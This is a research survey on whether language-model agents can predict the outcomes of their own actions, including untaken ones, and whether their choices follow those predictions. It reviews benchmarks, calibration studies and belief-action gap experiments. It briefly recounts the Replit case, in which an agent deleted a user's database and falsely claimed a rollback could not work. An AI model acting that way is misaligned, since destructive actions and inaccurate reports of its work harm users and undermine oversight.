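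*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) deals with a similar problem in training. It teaches a model to use a calculator by inserting the command partway through a solution and letting the model continue. The method favours places where the model already assigns the command a relatively high probability, so it is more likely to insert "calculate" after "To solve it, first" than where the word would interrupt a sentence.

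Forcing only plausible actions keeps the text natural, but it would leave out the actions the agent is surest to avoid, such as deleting a database. Those are also the actions it has had the least chance to learn about. A tester could instead tell the agent that someone else performed the action, or measure the outcome before the agent acts again. The first changes what the agent knows, and the second doesn't measure how the agent would cope afterwards.

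### Designs that already run the alternatives

Meng and colleagues' method comes closest to the test above, although they built it for training. A separate program predicts how much better each chosen action is than the alternatives. The method then replays a random sample of decisions and uses the results to correct those predictions, much as doubly robust estimation does. In a small artificial environment where they could calculate the right answers exactly, the predictions' typical error was 0.116, and replays reduced it to 0.067. Before correction, the program tended to underestimate how much a decision mattered. The method could test the agent itself if it used the agent's own stated predictions instead of the program's.

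*CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) runs alternatives only after an action fails. Suppose an agent has to find people aged at least 18 in a database but searches for those older than 18. CounterMem proposes up to four small changes to the failed action, tries each one from a copy of the same state, and saves those that improve the result for use in later tasks. With one language model, this raised scores on 12 benchmarks by an average of 12.6 percentage points.

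The full method tries proposed changes before saving them. In four of the six subject areas, it raised the scores of two types of agent by 18.5 and 8.2 points. When the researchers skipped the trials, the gains fell to 5.2 and 2.1 points, which suggests that many of the proposed changes looked like improvements but weren't. However, the researchers didn't ask the agent how likely a change was to work, so the results don't measure how accurate its predictions are. The method also leaves out successful actions, and testing small changes can't show when the agent needed a completely different plan.

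Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, study what would have happened if a user had made a different request. In their experiment, a language model sets up a simulated mobile phone network and reports how well it performs. To find the true answer, they change the request and run the network again with the same random seed, the number that determines all its chance events. They then compare three ways of estimating that answer without knowing the seed:

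| Method | Average error in data speed | Average error in delay |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network again with new chance events | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Run a simpler simulator with new chance events | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Infer the original conditions, then run the simpler simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Once the simplified simulator used conditions inferred from the original run, it beat the network itself. Rerunning the network with new chance events shows what the other request usually leads to. That is the right comparison for a prediction made beforehand, but a poor guide to what would have happened on that occasion. Because the study changes the request and lets the agent respond, a prediction could be wrong about the agent's new action or about that action's effects.

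### Questions with and without right answers

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. Capability questions have a correct answer, while attitude questions ask for a view. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both. One capability question asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before playing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One attitude question asks what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do, as they do about Newcomb's problem.

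According to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the 2024 study found that models that did better on the capability questions and on general tests were more likely to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Newer models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. The current set, DTBench, has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, puts the score for random guessing on the capability questions at 40%. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, with another Claude model answering any questions Fable 5 refused.

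A model can earn that score without being able to predict what its own actions would do in a real system. The questions describe the situation in words, so the model can reason from the description without knowing how often rollbacks work.

The attitude questions may also partly measure ability. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, found that 84% of 5,760 answers from 15 models supported evidential decision theory. But the models scored 93.8% on questions about that theory and only 48.7% on questions about causal decision theory. A model that can't work out what causal decision theory recommends may choose the evidential answer for that reason alone.

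Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training compared each answer with others from the same group, so defecting always scored at least as well as the group's average. Afterwards, 24 of Kimi's answers to the 130 attitude questions had moved from the evidential to the causal side, and 2 had moved the other way. One commenter thought that even rivals of causal decision theory should probably recommend defecting under that scoring.

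*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* also retested seven models in early 2026, and all of them chose one box. The author then reduced the possible prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that taking one box would yield about $990 on average and taking two would yield about $1,010. Despite making the same prediction, DeepSeek switched to two boxes while Grok still took one. The test was informal and involved no real money.

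## How accurate are today's systems about what their actions would do?

Leading language models often predict the immediate result of an action correctly, but they are far from reliable. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they were right roughly half to three quarters of the time in simple text worlds, and about 70% of the time on checkable details of websites and software. They are less accurate when predicting several steps ahead. Almost all of these tests used actions that some agent had chosen to take. The central gap in the evidence is that few studies separate the actions a system would choose from those it would reject.

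### Text worlds

The simplest test is to give a model a situation and an action and ask what happens next. Li, Wang and colleagues ran this test in five text environments for *From Word to World* (2025). They recorded GPT-4o acting in four of them and used a public dataset for the fifth. They showed a model the record up to and including an action and asked for the environment's reply. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly and was right about whether the task was complete.

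| Model | Household | Science lab | Text adventure | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on records of these worlds | 99.9% | 99% | 71% | 79% |

In the fifth environment, where agents call outside software tools, no untrained model matched a single reply. The trained one matched 49%.

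Many of the early errors were probably in wording. Three examples raised GPT-5's score from 13% to 49%, though they show little about how a science lab works beyond the phrasing of the program's replies. Exact matching therefore understates how accurately the models predict outcomes. However, the household and science tests gave each model a full description of the starting state, which could include the contents of closed drawers. An agent choosing what to do wouldn't have that information.

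GPT-4o was the only model in this test asked to predict the results of actions it had chosen itself. With three examples, it scored 57% in the household world, 20 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, so choosing the actions gave it no obvious advantage.

According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the strongest models of 2024 did only modestly well at predicting the result when an action changed something in a text game. On that year's ByteSized32-State-Prediction benchmark, they had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the environment makes by itself.

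### Websites and software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, introduces a test of 2,170 predictions in seven kinds of environment. The actions came from two Claude models and three Qwen models working on established benchmarks, and the real environments supplied the correct results. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real result and marked it on five qualities, including format, factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps. The average mark, out of 100, was:

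| Environment | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | The Qwen team's trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 54 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Software engineering | 66 | 65 | 64 | 68 |
| Web pages | 52 | 51 | 55 | 51 |
| Desktop programs | 69 | 70 | 67 | 68 |
| Web search | 37 | 29 | 35 | 38 |
| All seven environments | 58 | 58 | 57 | 59 |

The average includes format, which models handled well, and factual accuracy, which was their weakest quality, so a mark of 58 doesn't mean that a model was right 58% of the time. Web search was hardest because it requires knowing what is on pages that constantly change.

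The marking is also lenient about facts that can determine which action is best. For command-line predictions, the judge is told to accept any plausible value for things that existed before the session began, such as the contents of a folder. That is reasonable for a simulator, which can't know them. But if an agent about to delete a database predicted that the backup folder contains last night's copy, the judge could give that prediction full marks even if the folder were empty.

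The team also wrote programs that check predictions with definite right answers. GPT-5.4 passed 73% of these checks on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71%. The team's own predictor passed 67%, which the paper's text ranks second, although its table shows two Claude models ahead of it. On the command line, GPT-5.4 passed 89% of the checks on errors, such as an attempt to delete a file that doesn't exist. All of those cases ended in an error, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would expect a working command to fail, which was the server agent's mistake about rollbacks. GPT-5.4 passed only 54% of the checks where the result depended on changes made earlier in the session.

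The test uses a mix of Claude Opus 4.6's own past actions and other agents' actions for Claude Opus 4.6, but only other models' actions for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would presumably have rejected some of these, but the scores don't separate them from the rest.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains models to describe the web page they expect next, and scores each description by whether a second model can use it alone to pick the real page from two candidates. A vague description such as "the page will update" scores no better than chance. The method would suit a test of untaken actions if the other candidate were the page that a rejected action leads to.

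An agent's reasoning while it works is a more direct source of its predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* searched the written reasoning of a Qwen3.5-35B model for explicit predictions about command-line tasks and compared each with what happened. The model was right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after it was trained to predict the results of actions. These figures cover only actions the model went on to take.

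### Several steps ahead

All these tests show the model the real history up to the action in question. An agent that compares long plans has to build each prediction on the one before, so mistakes carry forward. If a model gets 77% of single steps right and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 7% of the time.

The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that language models become substantially less accurate as they predict further ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites ENACT, a 2026 test of reasoning about physical settings, in which frontier models did little better than chance on multi-step predictions, while people were highly accurate on the same questions.

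Models trained on a particular world last longer. Li and colleagues had seven agents, including GPT-5, carry out tasks inside a trained model's imitation of each world, then replayed the same actions in the real one. In the household world, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 62% when the agents worked in the real world from the start. In the online shop, the figures were 20% and 30%. The imitation shop had to invent its search results, and starting it from real ones restored nearly all of the success that GPT-4o had lost. (A plan can succeed even if the imitation got some details wrong, so this is a looser standard than predicting every step.)

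The imitations were often less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, whose records they were trained on. In the science world, Li and colleagues trained one imitation on 4,000 records from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 records from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, kept 49% of its real success rate when it replayed actions from the first imitation and 81% when it replayed actions from the second. These figures are noisy because GPT-4o-mini solves only 13% of these tasks in the real world, but they suggest that a predictor does worse on kinds of action that are missing from its records, as the actions an agent rejects often are.

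### Success before the first step

Some tests ask a model only whether it will succeed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three models descriptions of command-line tasks and asked each for its probability of solving them. Each model then tried every task 32 times. One benchmark, TBLite, has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89. The predictions below are the actual success rates plus the average gaps that the researchers reported:

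| Model | TBLite, predicted | TBLite, actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The gaps on TBLite are 13, 22 and 38 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but not enough, so each gap grew by 2 or 3 points. The two small models could run on a consumer device, while GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models whose weights are public. The study didn't test the leading closed models.

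Average gaps between predicted and actual success rates hide large differences between tasks. On a task about a login system, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% and succeeded 26 times, or 81%. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B's prediction of 18% was more reasonable, since it succeeded only once.

Even GLM-5.2's predictions did little to distinguish tasks it would solve from tasks it wouldn't. Their average squared error on TBLite was 0.21. Predicting the model's overall success rate, 73%, for every task would have given an error of at most 0.20.

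The models attempted every task regardless of what they predicted, so each forecast could be checked against a result, which isn't possible for untaken actions. But a forecast of success for a whole task can't show which action a model is wrong about. The models also had trouble recognising success afterwards. When GLM-5.2 chose the most promising of 32 finished TBLite attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the chosen attempt had succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect judge.

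### When code works out the consequences

A model can choose badly because it doesn't work out the consequences, even if it could when asked. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that gives each listed option a probability in one step, without written reasoning.

In one test, Jev played games in which each player picks one of three actions and a table shows the payoffs for every combination. In one game, Jev's average payoff is 78 for action C and 46 for action B. But the opponent has one action that is best for them whatever Jev does, and against it, Jev would get 83 from B and only 62 from C. Jev gave C a probability of 79%. When the researchers told it what the opponent would do, it gave B a probability of 96%.

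There were 90 games like this, where the action with the highest average payoff is the wrong choice. Jev chose correctly in 33% of them, no better than a random pick, and in 98% when the researchers told it the opponent's action. It could usually have predicted that action itself, since its predictions were right 90% of the time when the researchers asked for them separately. Yet it chose no better in games where its separate prediction was right. When the researchers gave Jev its own prediction before it chose, it chose correctly in 94% of the games.

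These games are a rare case where the predictions also cover actions not taken, because most real environments don't come with a payoff table. Given the opponent's move, the table shows Jev's payoff for each of its three options, including the two it rejects.

The same remedy worked in the household world. Jev alone solved 31% of 134 new games. It often failed because it went straight for an object or place named in the task. When asked to put a clean knife in a drawer, for example, it took an unwashed knife to the drawer. Jev solved 87% when a program tried the available commands in a copy of the game and wrote each result beside its command. The program also listed what each command would make possible next, such as washing the knife at the sink, so it did some of the planning. A model that reasons in writing before it chooses may need less of this help.

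### Predictions that experience can refute

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores its predictions as rules about what effect an action has under a certain condition. The system proposes rules when a result contradicts its prediction or when it lacks a fact it needs for a decision, and it can run experiments to test them. It uses a rule for decisions only after the rule has held on separate occasions, and it narrows or removes rules when it finds counterexamples.

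In one household task, an agent had to cool a mug. Without learned rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted that the command to cool the mug would work, even though the fridge was across the kitchen. The command did nothing, and the agent never finished the task. With a rule learned from cooling bread and lettuce, the model predicted that the command would fail unless the agent stood at the open fridge. The agent went there first and finished the task.

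The researchers measured accuracy on 1,500 recorded actions in each of two text worlds, taken from episodes that had played no part in forming the rules:

| Prediction by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Household, without rules | Household, with rules | Science, without rules | Science, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the resulting state exactly right | 66% | 76% | 60% | 64% |
| Gets right whether the action will work at all | 85% | 85% | 75% | 81% |

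A rival system, WorldEvolver, scored higher, at 88%, on predicting whether an action would work in the science world. The test ignores differences in wording, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues. It also doesn't distinguish actions Haiku would have chosen from those it would have rejected.

Experiments mattered most where the model's assumptions were wrong. In one set of small puzzles, a red key matched the door but never opened it. A blue key worked for the first 20 rounds, then, without warning, only a green key did. The full system solved 79% of 240 rounds. Without experiments, it solved fewer than 1% because its rules never gained enough support to be used. Requiring that support to come from separate occasions made no clear difference. In another set, the system solved 68% of rounds when rules could guide actions after a single success, compared with 70%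 for the full version.

The strictest test required numerical predictions. GPT-5.4 had to find the formula linking a crystal's properties to the frequency that activates a reactor. It recorded its prediction for a new crystal before trying that crystal. In one case it predicted 5,311.6 Hz, and the reactor activated at 5,312 Hz. It confirmed a formula this way in 10 of 12 easier cases and 8 of 12 harder ones.

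### Actions that nobody took

When a prediction leads an agent to change its planned action, the original action usually goes untested. In the household world, agents replaced 1,115 drafted actions because of EvoBelief's rules. Wang and colleagues found that the new action had exactly the predicted effect in 907 of these cases. In 199 the result was unclear, and in 9 the environment rejected the action. But the agents never tried the drafted actions, so nobody knows how many would have worked just as well.

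The same gap appears when a model rejects an action. In the online shop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents predict the outcome before paying and keep shopping if they expected failure. With up to two checks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51% to 53% and GPT-4-turbo's from 18% to 33%, which suggests that many of the rejections were right. But because nobody completed the rejected purchases, the results don't show how many would have succeeded.

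A model can score well overall and still fail completely at predicting the results of actions it would reject. Suppose nine out of ten actions in a test are ones the model would choose, and it predicts 75% of all results correctly. It could be right about 83% of the actions it would choose and none of those it would reject. Researchers could check this with little extra work by using existing records, asking each model what it would have done at every step, and scoring the two groups separately. Those records would still lack actions that no competent agent takes, such as deleting a live database.

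Outside experiments, someone usually has to try an action the agent ruled out to find out whether the agent was wrong about it. In the Replit case of July 2025, Jason Lemkin reported that he recovered his data with a rollback that the agent had said wouldn't work. If he had taken the agent's word, the error would probably have gone unnoticed. That one success refuted the agent's claim, but it is much weaker evidence of how often rollbacks succeed, since a success is only seven times as likely if the true chance is 0.7 as it is if the chance is 0.1.

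## Do systems choose in line with their own predictions?

AI systems sometimes choose in line with their own predictions. When a model estimates its chance of success and then decides whether to try, its decision is usually consistent with the estimate. But when researchers ask about the facts and the action separately, models often get the facts right and still choose badly. The studies test different kinds of belief, and only one study has models predict the result of an action at the moment they decide whether to take it.

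### Contracts that a model can refuse

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic contracts for short programming tasks. A correct program earned a dollar, an incorrect one lost a dollar, and refusing cost nothing. In a single reply, the model gave a percentage chance that it could solve the task, then accepted or refused the contract. It received nine contracts in a row, along with the result of each one it accepted. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its prediction.

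The researchers had already found 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. From these they built all 512 possible sequences of nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable. Half the contracts across these sequences were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, and one that always knew what it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract. The outcome of an untaken action is usually unknown, but here the researchers already knew whether a model could have done the work it refused, so they could score that prediction too.

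All the models were too optimistic. Half the contracts were unsolvable, but every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth one. Its profit rose because it accepted fewer contracts, not because it got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

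Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' decisions followed their predictions by looking for a cut-off probability above which a model accepted and below which it refused. They let the cut-off vary with how much the model had earned so far. For every model, the best-fitting cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions. The researchers concluded that the models choose roughly rationally given their own estimates, but do poorly because those estimates are too high.

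A model that accepts almost every contract can pass this test even if its predictions play no part in its decisions. If it accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off of zero reproduces 95% of its decisions. The result is more informative for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later contracts, where always accepting would match only about half of its decisions.

A further check adds less than it seems to. The researchers calculated how much each model would have to value money for its cut-offs to make sense. If $u(w)$ is the value of having earned $w$ dollars, a model whose prediction is exactly at the cut-off $p$ should be indifferent between accepting and refusing:

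$$p\,[u(w+1)-u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)]$$

Every model valued larger sums of money more than smaller ones, as a rational agent should, but this isn't separate evidence of rationality because the equation guarantees it for any cut-off between 0 and 1.

The calculation shows that the models acted cautiously, with cut-offs above 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.7, each extra dollar would be worth only three sevenths as much as the one before, which is extreme risk aversion when so little is at stake. The models were told to maximise profit, for which the right cut-off is 0.5, but they were also told to decline contracts they weren't confident about and warned that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. A high cut-off could therefore reflect caution, obedience to the instructions, or a real estimate lower than the stated one.

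Caution can make up for bad predictions. Suppose a model assigns a 0.9 chance of success to every task it can solve and 0.7 to every task it can't. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts everything and earns nothing. With a cut-off of 0.8, it accepts only the solvable tasks and earns 50 cents per contract. If profit is the only goal, refusing a task rated at 0.7 is unsound, but it works here because the estimate is far too high. The server agent that rolled back despite its low estimate for rollbacks also did well because its estimate was wrong.

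### Walking into walls

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model received the whole grid and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs, and compared the move the model gave immediately with the move it gave after reasoning in writing.

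They estimated the model's beliefs mainly from its internal activity. Small programs called probes learned to read off where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Another program inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it chose. Together, these gave an expected regret for each move, by the model's own apparent beliefs and values. (The division of regret in the failed-service example used true values instead.)

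Let $v(s,a)$ be the value of the position that move $a$ leads to from state $s$, and let $E$ be an average over the states the agent might be in, according to the probes. The expected regret of move $a$ then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\max_{a'} E[v(s,a')] - E[v(s,a)]}_{\text{belief-action gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{E\bigl[\max_{a'} v(s,a')\bigr] - \max_{a'} E[v(s,a')]}_{\text{value of perfect state information}}$$

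The *belief-action gap* is the expected value an agent loses by not making the best move given its uncertain beliefs. The *value of perfect state information* is the expected value it could gain, over that best move, by learning the exact state before it moves. In an example that Okcu and colleagues made up, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up, the best single move, has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a belief-action gap of 1.48. An agent that first learned its exact state could expect 5.34, so the value of perfect state information is 1.39.

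The averages over all 3,194 decisions were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs became less precise. In states outside their training data, the probes correctly identified the agent's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after.

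The model probably had not lost track of its position, since the grid was still in its input. On 15 decisions, it correctly answered every direct question about which neighbouring squares had walls, while the probes made mistakes in most directions. The probes read the last few words before the model acts, and after long reasoning those words may carry less information about position. The rise from 0.214 to 0.314 could therefore come from the probes rather than from the model's beliefs.

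The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing at random among four moves. The researchers fitted the values to the model's moves separately for each condition. A better fit makes the moves look more consistent with the values, so it may account for some of the fall in the gap.

The main limit for studying predictions is that the probes decode beliefs about the current state. Okcu and colleagues used the real rules of the grid to work out where each move would lead. Suppose a model knew its position but thought it could walk through walls. If it walked into one, their method would count this as an error of choice, although the error was in the model's prediction.

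Three decisions come closer to testing a prediction. In each, the model tried to move into a wall. When the researchers asked separately about the same grid, it correctly said a wall was in the way. These cases came from a set of 13 decisions the researchers selected mostly because they were mistakes, so they show this can happen but not how often. The question may also have prompted the model to check something it hadn't checked before moving.

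Broader evidence indicates that the model's moves could get worse while its knowledge of the grid stayed the same. For 46 decisions, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning at many points and asked it which move it preferred, along with six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those changes. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers were right before and after 66 of these switches.

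### Right facts, wrong action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) made a similar comparison in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, with 18 systems and 19,663 situations. Most of the situations came from text games, and the rest from customer service, tool use, web browsing and programming. Each system picked the next action from a list. It also answered separate questions, such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was carrying or whether the rules allowed a particular action. Seventeen of the systems were fast models that pick an option without written reasoning, like Jev, the model described earlier that failed to use its correct predictions of an opponent's move. The other was GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers.

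The share of situations with each combination of answers was:

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Eikos-27B | 69.1% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 4.6% |
| Jev | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Torchcast-27B | 60.4% | 25.3% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
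| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% |

When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had every fact right between 73% and 85% of the time. This is partly because they rarely get facts wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol had every fact right in 94% of all situations and in 85% of those where it chose wrongly. If its facts had no connection with its choices, the second figure would also be 94%. It chose wrongly about 10% of the time when all its facts were right and 30% of the time when at least one was wrong, so getting the facts right does seem to matter.

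Some of the actions marked wrong were optimal. Li and colleagues calculated how each action in the text games would affect the shortest route to finishing the game. Of the actions they had marked wrong for GPT-6.1 Sol even though it got the facts right, 34% were optimal in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third. But the errors were not just random. In 141 situations, all 14 of the reasonably accurate fast systems got the facts right and the action wrong. If their errors had fallen at random among similar situations, no such situations would be expected.

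The factual questions might have left out something that the choice depended on. To rule this out, the researchers generated 1,200 situations in which an ordered list of rules and four facts fully determined the right action. Jev could state those facts almost perfectly, but how well it chose depended on how it received them:

| Information given to Jev | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| History of events | 79.1% |
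| History and four irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| History and Jev's own answers about the facts | 96.8% |
| History and the four relevant facts | 97.4% |
| A list of the facts, without the history | 100% |

Jev could read the facts and apply the rules separately, but it often failed to do both at once. Of the 251 errors it made from the history alone, 125 applied a later rule when an earlier one should have taken priority, and 103 acted on a true fact that the rules didn't mention. A short program that applied the rules to Jev's own answers chose correctly 99.6% of the time.

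GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 92.8% of these situations, and its errors had a different cause. In 60 of the 86 errors, it had got at least one of the four facts wrong. Giving it its own answers didn't help, because those answers contained the same mistakes.

In real household games, Jev also had trouble deciding what to do next, choosing correctly in 71.6% of 644 game situations. Listing the relevant facts added about 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as going to the sink, added 16. Yet in 37% of its errors, Jev gave the right facts and sub-goal when asked separately, then chose an action that didn't pursue that sub-goal.

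In the customer-service tests, models often failed to act on facts they could report. The researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Jev and three other models answered every question about the changed records correctly, but they switched to the required action in only 22% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues describe a related failure in *LLMs are greedy agents* (2026). According to Li and colleagues, the paper found that models can state a good strategy but fail to act on it. A *greedy* agent takes whichever option looks best now, as the server agent did when it gave up on rollbacks after one failure. A greedy model might correctly explain why it should try the less familiar option and still pick the familiar one.

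### Does better prediction lead to better action?

If choices depend on predictions, training a model to predict more accurately should help it act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, in the household game ALFWorld. They showed the model a situation and an action, and had it predict the game's reply several times. A program gave each prediction a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to a target text and 0 otherwise, and training made the higher-scoring predictions more likely.

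They trained one version of the model with the game's true replies as targets. For another they used real replies from the wrong situations, so that the model learned to predict things that wouldn't happen. For a third they ignored the predictions and set each reward by a virtual coin toss. They then had every version play the game, choosing from a list of the available actions:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps where no action was carried out |
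|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 63% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 19% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 20% |

Training on true targets raised the success rate by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched targets raised it by 23.1 points, even though it made the predictions much worse than the untrained model's. Random rewards, which carried no information about the game, raised it by 18.9 points. Evaluators who compared only the untrained model with the one trained on true targets would have attributed the gain to better prediction, when most of it came from something else.

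Much of the improvement seems to have come from getting better at issuing commands that worked. The untrained model's commands failed on 63% of steps, and it spent a quarter of its steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions. Every form of training greatly reduced both problems. The trained models also compared possible actions more often before choosing. The results don't explain why a coin toss would teach a model to do this.

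When Che and colleagues removed the list of available actions, the model trained on true targets succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the model trained on mismatched targets and 14.3% for the one trained on random rewards. The untrained model almost never succeeded. The researchers also repeated the mismatched-target training with the rewards shuffled among predictions for the same situation. Prediction accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, but the success rate when the model had the list fell from 34.6% to 31.7%.

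In one game, the version trained on mismatched targets succeeded despite a wrong prediction. It had to heat an apple, which it was holding in front of an open microwave. It reasoned that using the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't inside. It considered the stove, then decided to try the microwave "just in case". The microwave heated the apple, and the model finished the task. If it had followed its prediction, it would have gone to the stove.

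Predictions may still play a part in the model's choices despite these results. The instructions in prediction training described the model as a "world model" that should predict the next observation, while the instructions during play described it as an agent that should choose an action. The model may have learned to give false answers when instructed to predict, while still expecting the right outcomes when it played. Nobody measured what it expected from each option when it chose, apart from what it happened to write in its reasoning.

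Results from a 7-billion-parameter model also can't establish what prediction training would do for a much stronger one. A model that wastes 63% of its steps can improve a great deal just by learning to issue valid commands. Accurate predictions might account for more of any improvement in a model that already issues valid commands, since it has little to gain that way. They might also matter more where a wrong action has serious consequences, since a failed command in this game only uses up a turn. The 2.75-point gap between true and mismatched targets is uncertain too, because another training run with the same settings could give a different result.

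### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Choice | How the researchers measured beliefs | Written reasoning before the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Accept or refuse a programming task | Stated probability of success, in the same reply | No | Choices mostly fit the stated probabilities |
| Okcu and colleagues | Move through a grid | Internal activity and separate questions | Compared with and without | Moves fit the decoded beliefs better after reasoning |
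| Li and colleagues | Pick an action from a list | Separate factual questions | Only GPT-6.1 Sol | The six most accurate systems chose wrongly in 10% to 21% of cases with correct facts |
| Che and colleagues | Play a household game | Separate test of predictions | Yes | Large changes in accuracy made little difference to success |

The format of the question probably explains some of the disagreement. In the contract experiment, the model wrote its probability just before its decision, so it could use that number when deciding. Other results suggest that such text strongly affects a model's answers. Jev's accuracy on the generated situations rose from 79% to 97% when it could see its own answers. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the grid model's reasoning that named its second-choice move as correct. The model switched to that move every time when it had given the move it would otherwise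 have made a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed its preference only about 10% of the time.

Asking a model for a prediction may therefore make its choices more consistent with that prediction. An agent that acts without writing down its predictions might follow them less closely than the contract experiment suggests. Researchers could check this by offering the same contracts to copies of the model without first asking them for a probability.

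The contract decision was also unusually simple because it depended on one number. The generated situations required a model to find several facts in a long history and apply rules in the right order. Jev made no mistakes when it had only a list of the facts, so it had trouble combining scattered information. A model could follow its estimates when it accepts or refuses a job and still lose track of them partway through the job.

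A more basic difference is what the researchers counted as a belief. Barkan and colleagues asked the model to predict its chance of success if it took the job. The grid study and *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* mainly measured beliefs about the current situation. Suppose an agent has to put a clean knife in a drawer. It knows that the knife in its hand is dirty, but puts it in the drawer anyway. It may have wrongly expected this to complete the task, in which case its choice was sound given that prediction. Or it may have correctly expected the task to fail and made a bad choice anyway. Asking the agent whether the knife is dirty wouldn't show which of these happened, so some of the errors that look like bad choices may be bad predictions.

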